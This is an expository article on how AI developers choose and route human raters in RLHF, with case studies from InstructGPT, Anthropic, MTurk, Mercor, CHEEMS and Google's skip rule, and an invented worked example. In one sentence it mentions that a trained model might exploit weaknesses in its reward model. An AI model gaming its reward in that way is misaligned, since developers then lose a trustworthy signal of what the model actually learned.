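# Rater Routing and Assignment in AI Feedback Pipelines

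## What is rater routing, and why might it set values?

Rater routing means deciding which person judges which output of an AI model. Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare, score or correct their models' answers, then adjust the models to produce more of what those people approved. The literature calls these people raters, annotators, labelers or AI trainers. A person or a piece of software has to decide which rater sees a question about tax law, which one sees a request for a joke about a politician, and which requests go to a doctor.

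Much of rater routing is ordinary quality control, such as giving medical questions to people who know medicine. But on some questions, two competent people will prefer different answers without either being mistaken. Choosing who rates those questions may also mean choosing how the model should behave. Whether this happens often enough, and with enough effect, to matter is an empirical question.

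### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. This makes it fluent, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the model will also tend to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful and biased speech. The usual correction is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI published an unusually full account of RLHF in 2022, when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

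Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user types), and the model learned to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine ranked answers gave 36 pairs, each marked with the answer the rater preferred. They used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts what raters would choose. Third, the main model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human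 Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that developers commonly penalise the model for drifting far from its earlier version, since it might otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

In that last step, the reward model extrapolated from the raters' recorded choices to prompts they had never seen, with no human judging anything. This is how a few dozen people can shape a system with a very large number of users.

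The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In words: the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on how much higher a's reward is than b's, by way of an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. In the symbols that Liu and colleagues use, lightly adapted:

P(a preferred to b, given x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

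Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and e is about 2.718. If a scores 3 and b scores 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 choices in 100 should go to a. Equal scores give 50 in 100. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training uses the formula in reverse, finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 75% of the choices on a pair favour a, that pair alone implies a reward difference of about +1.1. If the pair had instead gone to people of whom only 25% favour a, the difference would be −1.1, and training would push the model away from the answer it would otherwise have learned to give. The formula has symbols for the prompt and the answers but not for the rater.

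Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the preference pairs. The choice of rater matters in the same way, because the pairs still record raters' judgments.

### Five points at which someone chooses the rater

Developers rarely deal with raters one by one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes how they usually buy preference data. The developer signs a contract with a vendor that recruits and manages raters, and the two agree on detailed instructions. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and developers must book people for mathematics or coding well in advance. Control over who judges what is therefore spread along the supply chain and can be exercised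 at any of five points.

- At admission, someone sets the test, credential or background that a person needs before rating anything. OpenAI's researchers ran their own screening test. A developer can also leave this to the vendor.
- Within the pool, someone sorts raters into tiers, such as generalist and expert, which open some tasks and close others. The vendor may do this from its own records, or the developer may write the tiers into the contract.
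- At assignment, a particular prompt goes to a particular rater. A project manager can make the match, but so can platform software. A queue that hands the next task to the next free person is a routing rule too, even if nobody thinks of it as one.
- A rater who has received a prompt may be able to skip it or escalate it, meaning pass it to an expert, a reviewer or the developer's staff. The rater makes this choice, within a rule that somebody else wrote. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes a case in which Google changed the rule and its vendor, GlobalLogic, passed the change on; Android Authority quotes the new wording, which told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand."
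- Removal takes a rater out of the pool. The vendor or developer may act on complaints, or software may act on a score, for instance how often the rater departs from answers the developer has marked as correct.

Removing annotators is easy to overlook because it looks like routine maintenance. Coyne lists, among the open design questions, whether annotators should be removed for giving too many unexpected responses. If the score for unexpected responses measures disagreement with other annotators, a rule meant to remove careless annotators will also remove careful ones who hold a minority view.

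Routing is distinct from written instructions and aggregation, which also shape the data. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could favour different answers to the same prompt under the two sets of instructions, with no change in routing. Aggregation is how a developer combines several judgments of one item, by majority vote, by averaging or by keeping them all.

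A developer can aggregate judgments only if it has paid for more than one per item. To save money, OpenAI's researchers had most of the InstructGPT comparisons labeled only once, by whichever of the 40 or so contractors received them. Saving money this way makes routing more important, because each label reflects only one person's preference.

### Reducing error and setting values

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what leading developers have published about their methods, argues that choices about objectives and data determine what a model learns far more than the optimization algorithm does. It calls those choices "inherently normative," which seems too sweeping for routing because some routing decisions only lower the error rate.

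Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and the model drafts two answers. One gives 4 grams, the usual limit, and the other gives 8 grams but reads more smoothly. A rater with no medical training might pick the smoother answer, but a pharmacist would not. Sending the prompt to the pharmacist reduces error, and the first rater would agree with the pharmacist's choice if shown a reference book.

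Suppose a man with advanced cancer asks what his options are. One draft response sets out the likely course of the illness, what happens if he stops treatment, hospice care, and assisted dying where the law allows it. The other asks how much he wants to know, speaks mostly about comfort and support, and suggests that he raise the rest with his doctors. A palliative care physician may well prefer the frank answer and a hospice chaplain the gentle one. A second physician may side with the chaplain, and a disability campaigner may object to any list of options that includes assisted dying. They can disagree like this even though they all understand the task and know the facts. Whoever chooses the raters for this kind of prompt is therefore making a value-setting decision, one that changes which of several defensible behaviours the model learns, and may be thinking only about credentials.

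Research on labeling makes much the same distinction. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) reserve the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a faulty interface. They call legitimate disagreement "human label variation" and argue that developers should preserve it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from signal, which it locates in tasks where raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

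In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual judgments in two public datasets that had several raters per item. Raters diverged on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The researchers then classified the causes in samples of these cases, allowing more than one per case. Factual mistakes and garbled outputs played a part in 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Most of the rest reflected differences in what individual raters wanted from an answer.

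That is good evidence that disagreement is mostly not error, but weaker evidence that routing sets important values, because much of the disagreement concerned taste. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32% respectively. A model that learns to prefer bulleted lists has learned one of several defensible behaviours, but few people would consider the choice important. Some disagreements were more serious. One MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer rejected the premise while the other offered a list. Disagreements over safety made up 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases, so the share of morally contested prompts seems to vary greatly between datasets.

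Error and variation are also hard to tell apart. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues recommend clearer guidelines to reduce error, and these often work. But a guideline that said "always list every legal option" would also make the raters of the cancer prompt agree, by deciding the question for them. A developer therefore can't identify errors by tightening the instructions and seeing which disagreements go away.

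Many prompts also contain both kinds of question. A lawyer can look up whether assisted dying is legal where the man lives. But a pharmacist has no special standing to settle whether an answer about paracetamol should include a warning about overdose, or ask why the user wants to know. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions for similar reasons, so that each can have its own pipeline. Routing by topic alone, such as sending every medical prompt to a clinician, gives both kinds of question to the same person.

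Some early evidence indicates that the choice of rater matters less than all this suggests. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, who did not take the screening test and produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. The result is reassuring about broad quality but not very informative about contested prompts, because a few reversals there would barely change an average over everything customers asked. The researchers called for more work on inputs where people disagree. They also named their own instructions and the customers whose prompts made up the data as influences on the model's behaviour, so routing can only partly determine whose preferences a model reflects.

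### Rubrics, AI judges and the share left to people

By 2026, preference pairs were only one way human judgment entered training. Another was the rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are softer (language that stimulates curiosity). An AI judge scores each answer against the list, and the score serves as the reward.

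An expert writes a rubric once per prompt, and its criteria then apply to every answer the model tries. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 402 prompts with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria each, and the AI judging for the whole run cost roughly $12. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) credits part of the success of expert rubrics to the way they concentrate the training signal in a small number of careful examples. The choice of each rubric writer therefore matters more than the choice of each rater who compares two answers. If the expert who writes the rubric for the cancer prompt includes "mentions hospice care" and leaves out "asks how much the patient wants to know," that decision affects how every training answer to that prompt is scored.

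Developers can also bring people in after the AI judge. In *APTER* (2026), a training method that uses expert-grounded rubrics, human annotations, where available, can replace or calibrate the judge's scores. Developers can also reserve experts for the final evaluation. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 health prompts with AI-generated rubrics, then graded it on 500 other prompts using expert-written rubrics.

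Human checks on AI judges also use routing rules. To validate an AI judge, *RouterWorld* (2026) had human annotators compare model answers with reference answers and told them to skip ambiguous cases, including subjective dialogue. This keeps the labels clean but leaves the judge unchecked on cases where people might disagree.

However, much of the feedback that trains current models comes from other AI models and involves no rater. Lambert writes that AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate. Price helps explain why, since he estimates that a human preference judgment costs from $1 to more than $10 per prompt and an AI judgment less than one cent. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes an RLHF dataset of 1.25 million prompts assembled without human annotators, although people still ranked answers for one of the evaluation sets.

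Lambert says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, but that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that it remains useful. Humans probably make a small share of the judgments, but their influence could be much larger, because developers use human data to get new capabilities started and as a standard for checking the AI judges. Lambert also cites research in which the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and most of the others to AI. A laboratory that does this makes a routing decision before any rater sees a prompt, and its human raters get the cases where the choice of person is most likely to affect the judgment.

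## How are raters qualified and matched to prompts?

OpenAI, in March 2022, and Anthropic, in April, described how they had picked the people whose judgments trained their chatbots, and their methods were nearly opposite.

### Two selections from 2022

OpenAI tested applicants against its own researchers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put an initial pool of candidates through four checks.

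1. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not. They counted anything that might stir strong negative feelings, including violent, sexual, judgmental and political text. Applicants marked the same set, and the researchers measured how often the two sides agreed.
2. Applicants ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
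3. Applicants wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on the first two checks and an average score of 6 on the third. The fourth check had no right answer, so they made the final choice by judgment, using anonymized records.

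Customers' prompts sometimes touched on controversial subjects, and OpenAI wanted contractors who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it instead used answers to the fourth question to help decide who joined the team. Ouyang and colleagues do not describe later using those answers to send prompts about a particular group to the contractors who had named it.

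Applicants scored higher on each of the first three checks when their judgment matched the researchers'. Agreement is mostly a test of care when an answer is garbled or plainly violent, but it is less clear what it tests for political text. An applicant in Dhaka and a researcher in San Francisco could disagree about whether a joke about a head of state is sensitive, and the applicant would score lower on the first check as a result. How much a 75% cutoff skews the pool toward the researchers' views depends on how much the applicants disagreed with one another to start with.

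Of the 19 screened contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, less often than the second group, whom OpenAI hired without the test and who agreed 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited raters mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and did not select them based on agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Workers talked with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke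 the model and chose the more harmful reply.

The researchers evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They used these evaluations to make a list of "select" workers, whom they kept on for the rest of the project. They also hired people through Upwork, with similarly light vetting, and banned a small number whose work was very poor.

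Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations probably judge answers well too. They also found it easier to read a sample of someone's writing than to check that person's labels. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would do as well as a smaller one checked more closely.

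When the researchers later measured agreement, they and the workers had made the same choice about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They called this poor next to OpenAI's results. Many of these workers would presumably have missed OpenAI's cutoff, but the comparison is loose because the two companies measured agreement on different material, and people disagree more when the two answers are close in quality.

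Anthropic also did not assign prompts to raters. Its workers wrote their own prompts and so rated the subjects that interested them, whereas OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written. Choosing workers for their conversation therefore also affected which topics the data covered. If one of the 20 prolific workers liked to argue about religion, that worker would have supplied a good share of both the questions and the judgments on religion.

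Before applying these filters, the researchers limited MTurk invitations to workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" status. They had tried the general and international pools and thought the quality was considerably lower, but they relied on spot-checks and did no systematic study.

### The gates on a crowdsourcing platform

MTurk lets its customers, called requesters, set conditions that workers must meet before accepting a task. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) describes the main kinds. Requesters can set a minimum number of approved tasks or a minimum approval rate, and they can select workers by location or by traits such as income and occupation. They can also give individual workers a private score from 0 to 100 and admit people by that score, so they can run a test once and keep a list of those who passed.

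Researchers often combine these conditions. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), which looked for "high-agreement workers" to judge summaries, opened its qualification task only to people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

A high approval-rate threshold selects for seniority as well as quality. A newcomer with one rejection in 50 tasks has a rate of 98% and fails a 99% threshold, while a veteran with 5,000 tasks can have 50 rejections and still pass. Rejections also don't always reflect bad work. In the 2023 paper's survey of 207 American workers, 22% said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. When requesters imposed a minimum time, 41.5% said they filled it by doing something else.

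In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) used records from TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk, to work out how many workers the usual requirements exclude. Close to 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks, so the then-standard requirement of 100 tasks and 95% approval excluded them. About 72% had completed fewer than 1,000, and a requirement like the one in *Needle in a Haystack* would have excluded all of them. The busiest 5.7% of workers did 42% of the tasks, so the small group that produced most of Anthropic's data was not unusual for MTurk.

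Masters status works differently because Amazon decides who gets it. Amazon says it uses "technology which analyzes Worker performance" to find people who have excelled across many tasks, and keeps monitoring them afterwards. *Crowdsourcing image analysis for plant phenomics to generate ground truth data* points out that Amazon does not publish the exact criteria, although experience and requesters' ratings are known to count. A developer that recruits only Masters is therefore selecting raters partly by criteria it does not fully know.

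Amazon may also have stopped granting Masters status. One respondent to the 2023 survey said that Amazon had not given it to anyone since 2019. If that is right, Anthropic's invitation reached nobody who had joined MTurk after that year. In the same survey, 55.9% of workers called the Masters requirement unreasonable, a larger share than for any other filter.

Several studies give some idea of who qualifies. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) applied four requirements at once (United States, Masters, 98% approval and 1,000 tasks) and recruited 564 people. Men and women were almost evenly represented. About 74% were between 31 and 55, 84% had undergraduate or postgraduate training, and 60% earned less than $60,000 a year.

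Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave the same questionnaire to three groups of American workers: one recruited with no conditions, one required to have a 95% approval rate, and one required to have Masters status. The questionnaire included five items to catch people who weren't reading, such as sums and a question about how far respondents agreed that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. At least 90% of the Masters got all five right, against fewer than 20% in each of the other groups. The strictest item was a little unfair, since only the strongest disagreement counted as correct, but the other two groups did badly on easier items as well.

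Each questionnaire also included two differently worded versions of every question. The two sets of answers had an average correlation of about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers recruited without conditions, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Requiring a 95% approval rate made no significant difference, probably because almost everyone on the platform meets that requirement.

The Masters requirement seems to remove a lot of careless work, but Trenge and Griffith found in *Master Turkers* that Masters gave less reliable answers than other workers on two established psychological scales. The choice of measure may explain some of this conflict. Shimoni and Axelrod warn that one common index of reliability can overstate the reliability of people who tick the same box for every question, because their answers are consistent.

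But the same requirement also changes who answers. Shimoni and Axelrod's Masters had an average age of 45, compared with 33 for the workers they recruited without conditions. The Masters' greater care reduces error, but their age could shift the model's behaviour if older and younger people prefer different answers. A requester who only wanted attentive workers may never consider this.

Screening that relies on what workers say about themselves is weaker. Wessling, Huber and Netzer show that as many as 80% of the people who complete a paid MTurk study may have misstated who they are or what they own to qualify. The problem is worst when a study looks for a rare group, and the impostors can answer the other questions differently from actual members of the group. In the 2023 survey, about half the workers said they would answer questions about age untruthfully, and about two in five said the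 same of gender. A developer that wants Muslim raters for prompts about Islam, for example, can't rely on workers' answers if it announces that requirement on an open platform.

### Experts by the hour

Vendors that recruit professionals offer to solve this by checking credentials. Their business grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains why. Models learned programming by trial and error against automatic tests of whether code runs, but no equivalent test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what good work looks like in their fields.

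One of the largest vendors, Mercor, began in 2023 as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It moved into training data when AI developers began asking it for professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

The feature follows a worker it calls Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and lost that work to AI. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up led her to a Mercor page that asked her to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received a message inviting her to apply to Mercor and did the interview, in which Melvin asked about her résumé. Some weeks after that, Mercor offered her a place if she signed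 a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers would review the results later in the process.

Mercor's advertisements show a similar sequence. One, titled *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants need either current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" plus two or three years' experience. Even twenty years' experience would not make up for a bachelor's degree from an ordinary college. Applicants must also own a fairly up-to-date Mac. They submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid assessment.

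These checks match a person to a project, but they don't show who within the project should judge which prompt, and later projects can require very different skills from those the person was first checked for. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her work evaluating conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysian and Vietnamese people practising their English. Her tasks included judging whether the chatbot's tone was suitable. The induction took place on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Such short notice favours whoever happens to be free, and copywriting experience doesn't make someone a good judge of what tone suits these learners.

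The job market also affects who is available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workers as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and artists, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that John, from Brighton in England, was about to start a doctorate in literature when he saw an advertisement for Outlier, a Scale AI platform. A newly qualified doctor between posts probably has more reason to answer such an advertisement than a consultant with a full list of patients.

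Pay differs between tiers of raters, and also within what looks like a single tier. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count of advertised rates, compared platforms on December 4, 2026, for roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's typical rate was $300 an hour, while Volga Partners, the lowest payer, advertised $24. Across kinds of work, the best-paying platform typically offered a little over four times as much as the worst. Advertised rates may differ from what people earn. Still, a lawyer who accepts $24 an hour is unlikely to be at the same career stage as one who insists on $300, and a developer that buys "legal experts" from both vendors will get two different groups of people.

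A developer that pays for a doctor's opinion may receive another AI model's output instead, even if the doctor's credential is genuine. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, summarizes a 404 Media report that some of the people training OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI. The 2023 survey of MTurk workers cites an earlier estimate that between 33% and 46% of workers on one summarizing task had used a language model. Monitoring software like Mercor's could catch some of this.

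Vendors often don't tell raters whom they are working for. Managers told Katya only that the work was for "the client," and nobody explained what the project was for. The generalist advertisement names "a leading AI lab." Developers have obvious commercial reasons for secrecy, and it may even help if it stops raters from guessing what a particular company would like to hear. But it is a drawback on subjective questions, because a rater who doesn't know what the model will be used for has to fall back on personal taste. A blunt answer about debt, for example, might suit a tool for accountants and be wrong for a helpline. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* recommends telling workers the purpose of a subjective task, including how the requester will use the results.

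How raters are removed is harder to trace than how they are recruited. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among workers' problems. Raters who can't tell what the score measures have good reason to give the answer they think most others will give. When a whole project ends suddenly, as Katya's first one did, everyone on it stops rating at once, however well they judge.

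### From prompt to annotator: the Cheems system

Few organizations have published the steps they follow between admitting a rater and accepting a label. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes those steps for a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. The project built two Chinese-language resources, a preference dataset for training reward models and a benchmark for testing them. It employed 29 professional annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, who worked eight-hour days.

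1. The researchers sorted it by category. For the preference dataset they used eight main categories, such as reasoning or creative writing, with dozens of subcategories.
2. An assignment system sent it to annotators according to its category, their expertise in the field and their past performance.
3. Two annotators judged it independently, neither seeing the other's work. The required level of agreement was 90%.
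4. Where they differed, they discussed the case and tried to reach a consensus. The written guidelines were supposed to decide it, and not anyone's personal judgment.
5. If a serious disagreement remained, the case went up to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team, and finally to the algorithm developers.
6. The data delivery team checked 30% of the finished labels, the data operations team independently checked another 30%, and the research team validated the final results. A later team could reject work that an earlier one had approved.

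Each annotator completed about 40 three-answer comparisons a day, spending about 12 minutes on each, and could use any tool to check facts. They first scored every answer against set criteria, then compared answers with equal scores, and finally checked the ranking against the scores. Each type of prompt had its own guidelines. To check the reviewers' work, the teams agreed on correct answers for some items and regularly slipped these items in among the rest.

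This seems a sound way to reduce error, but its effect on contested prompts depends on details that Wen and colleagues don't specify, including what "performance history" measures. If it measures how often reviewers overturned an annotator's labels, the system will send more work in a category to people who share the reviewers' preferences there. An annotator who knows the field equally well but prefers franker answers would gradually receive less of that work.

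Each step up the escalation ladder leads to people with more authority over the dataset, but not necessarily more knowledge of the subject. An algorithm developer has no special insight into whether a poem is moving or how gently to tell someone bad news, but does have the right to say how the company's model should behave. That may be a good reason to let the developer decide, though it means that the people who build the reward model settle the most stubborn disagreements, where a difference in values is most likely. Their rulings can then become guidelines for everyone below them.

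Even so, the annotators did not always agree. For the benchmark, the researchers collected five answers to each prompt and gave overlapping groups of three to different annotators. Some of the resulting preferences were circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. An algorithm found these circles and recorded the answers in them as ties. By the researchers' measure, about 20% to 22% of the human judgments were in conflict, compared with 26% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same prompts. Some of the circles must have come from mistakes and others may have come from annotators who wanted different things from an answer, but the algorithm treated both kinds the same way.

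The annotators labeled 3,260 prompts for the preference dataset, but their preferences also affected data well beyond those prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's judgments on 27,861 prompts.

A reward model trained only on the human labels scored 0.647 on the Cheems benchmark, against 0.549 for one trained on unfiltered GPT-4o labels. The benchmark's labels came from the same annotation process, which favors the human-trained model, but that model also scored higher on RewardBench, an outside benchmark in English, by 0.897 to 0.822. These experiments don't show how much the routing helped, because they compare people with an AI judge, not expert assignment with random assignment. Wen and colleagues also list the particular group of annotators as a possible source of bias in their data.

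### When raters may not pass a prompt on

The Cheems annotation system passed difficult cases from one annotator to someone else. A skip rule is the simplest version of this and has long been in use. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to click a Skip button when the request in a prompt was unclear to them.

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported, based on internal guidance it had seen, that Google's contractors could no longer skip tasks as freely. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions of the guidelines. Under the old ones, contractors at GlobalLogic were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate what they understood and add a note that the subject lay outside their field.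 They could now skip only when a large part of the information was missing or when the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping a prompt had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better." This assumes there was someone better in the queue, but nobody outside Google and GlobalLogic knows what happened to skipped prompts. They may have gone to a specialist, or to one generalist after another until someone overconfident accepted. In the second case, the old rule would have selected for overconfidence, and the new rule, with its honest note, could be an improvement.

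Google defended the change by saying that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, so a person who can't check a medical claim can still report that an answer is badly laid out. The company also told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems are working.

The first point is fair but limited. The second narrows the rule's effect without removing it. If Google uses these ratings only for measurement, then unlike the ratings in InstructGPT, they never enter a reward model. But companies measure their systems to decide what to change and which version to release. A version that scores well with raters is more likely to reach the public, so the choice of rater can still affect the model, though the effect is less direct and harder to trace. In a complaint reported by Fortune (2025), the union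 that represents some of these workers described their job more broadly, saying that around 1,800 GlobalLogic employees were "doing rating, labeling and training for Google's AI products."

Time limits also make unfamiliar prompts harder to rate. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a Guardian investigation in which one GlobalLogic rater described having to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. The Cheems annotators had about as long for each comparison, though the tasks may differ, and they received prompts in fields they knew. A rater who gets an unfamiliar question about drug interactions, and is not allowed to pass it on, can learn little of the relevant pharmacology in ten minutes.

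The rule's effect depends on how Google uses the notes. It could discard the accuracy scores from raters who say they don't know the subject and keep their layout scores. If it averages all the scores together, the results for specialist answers will largely reflect style, because that is what the raters were able to judge.

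## How does the choice of rater enter what a model learns?

Once a developer averages a set of scores, nobody can tell from the average who gave them. Preference data has a similar gap, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and possibly the rater's state at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose, as a hypothesis to test, that people who work for long periods under distressing conditions may come to prefer different answers.

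*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all deployed systems assume a single human teacher, despite the disagreements that OpenAI and Anthropic measured. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result of training as a "mythical user," an imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's combined choices. Routing affects whose choices are combined.

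### The mixed preference rate

Suppose the raters who might judge a prompt fall into two groups, A and B. A share q of the judgments comes from group A and the rest from group B. If group A picks the first answer at a rate pA, and group B picks it at a rate pB, the rate in the pooled data is

p = q·pA + (1 − q)·pB

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

r(first) − r(second) = ln(p / (1 − p))

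where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the mixture for any number of rater types, as an average over all of them. The rates pA and pB describe people's preferences. Routing changes only q, and that is enough to change p.

However, routing can change which answer wins only if the majorities of the two groups disagree. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B prefer the same answer, p stays between 0.70 and 0.95 whatever the mix of raters, and only the size of the gap changes.

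The formula also doesn't show whether a developer who changes the raters has reduced error or changed whose values the ratings reflect. Sending the paracetamol prompt to more pharmacists raises p for the correct dose, just as sending the cancer prompt to more physicians might raise p for the frank answer.

Collecting more labels doesn't help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that rater effects average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, whereas a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging. Ten times as many judgments from the same pool give a more precise estimate of that pool's p. This matters even when each prompt gets only one label, as most did for InstructGPT, because the reward model in effect learns a rate across many similar prompts.

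### A worked example

Suppose raters again compare the frank and cautious draft answers to the man with advanced cancer who asks what his options are. In this invented example, group A prefers the frank answer 80% of the time and group B prefers it 25% of the time. Group A makes up 40% of the applicants, and everyone does the same amount of work. If the developer accepts all of them, the overall preference rate for the frank answer is p = 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.47. The reward gap is −0.12, so the cautious answer scores slightly higher.

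Now the developer adds a qualification test. Applicants judge 20 pairs of answers and must agree with the developer's key on at least 15. None of the pairs concerns cancer, but the people who wrote the key like directness, so group A raters have an 85% chance of agreeing with the key on each pair, and group B raters have a 65% chance. By the binomial distribution, about 93% of group A and 25% of group B pass. Out of 100 applicants, roughly 37 from group A and 15 from group B remain, so the pool is now about 72% A. The rate p rises to about 0.64 and the frank answer wins, although no rater has changed their mind and the developer has never discussed how to talk to dying patients.

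Later a project manager routes end-of-life prompts to a specialist team, and only 10% of that team happen to belong to group A. For these prompts p falls to about 0.31, and the cautious answer wins by a wider margin than at the start.

| Who judges the prompt | Share from group A | p | Reward gap | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40% | 0.47 | −0.12 | Cautious |
| Applicants who pass the test | 72% | 0.64 | +0.59 | Frank |
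| Specialist team | 10% | 0.31 | −0.82 | Cautious |

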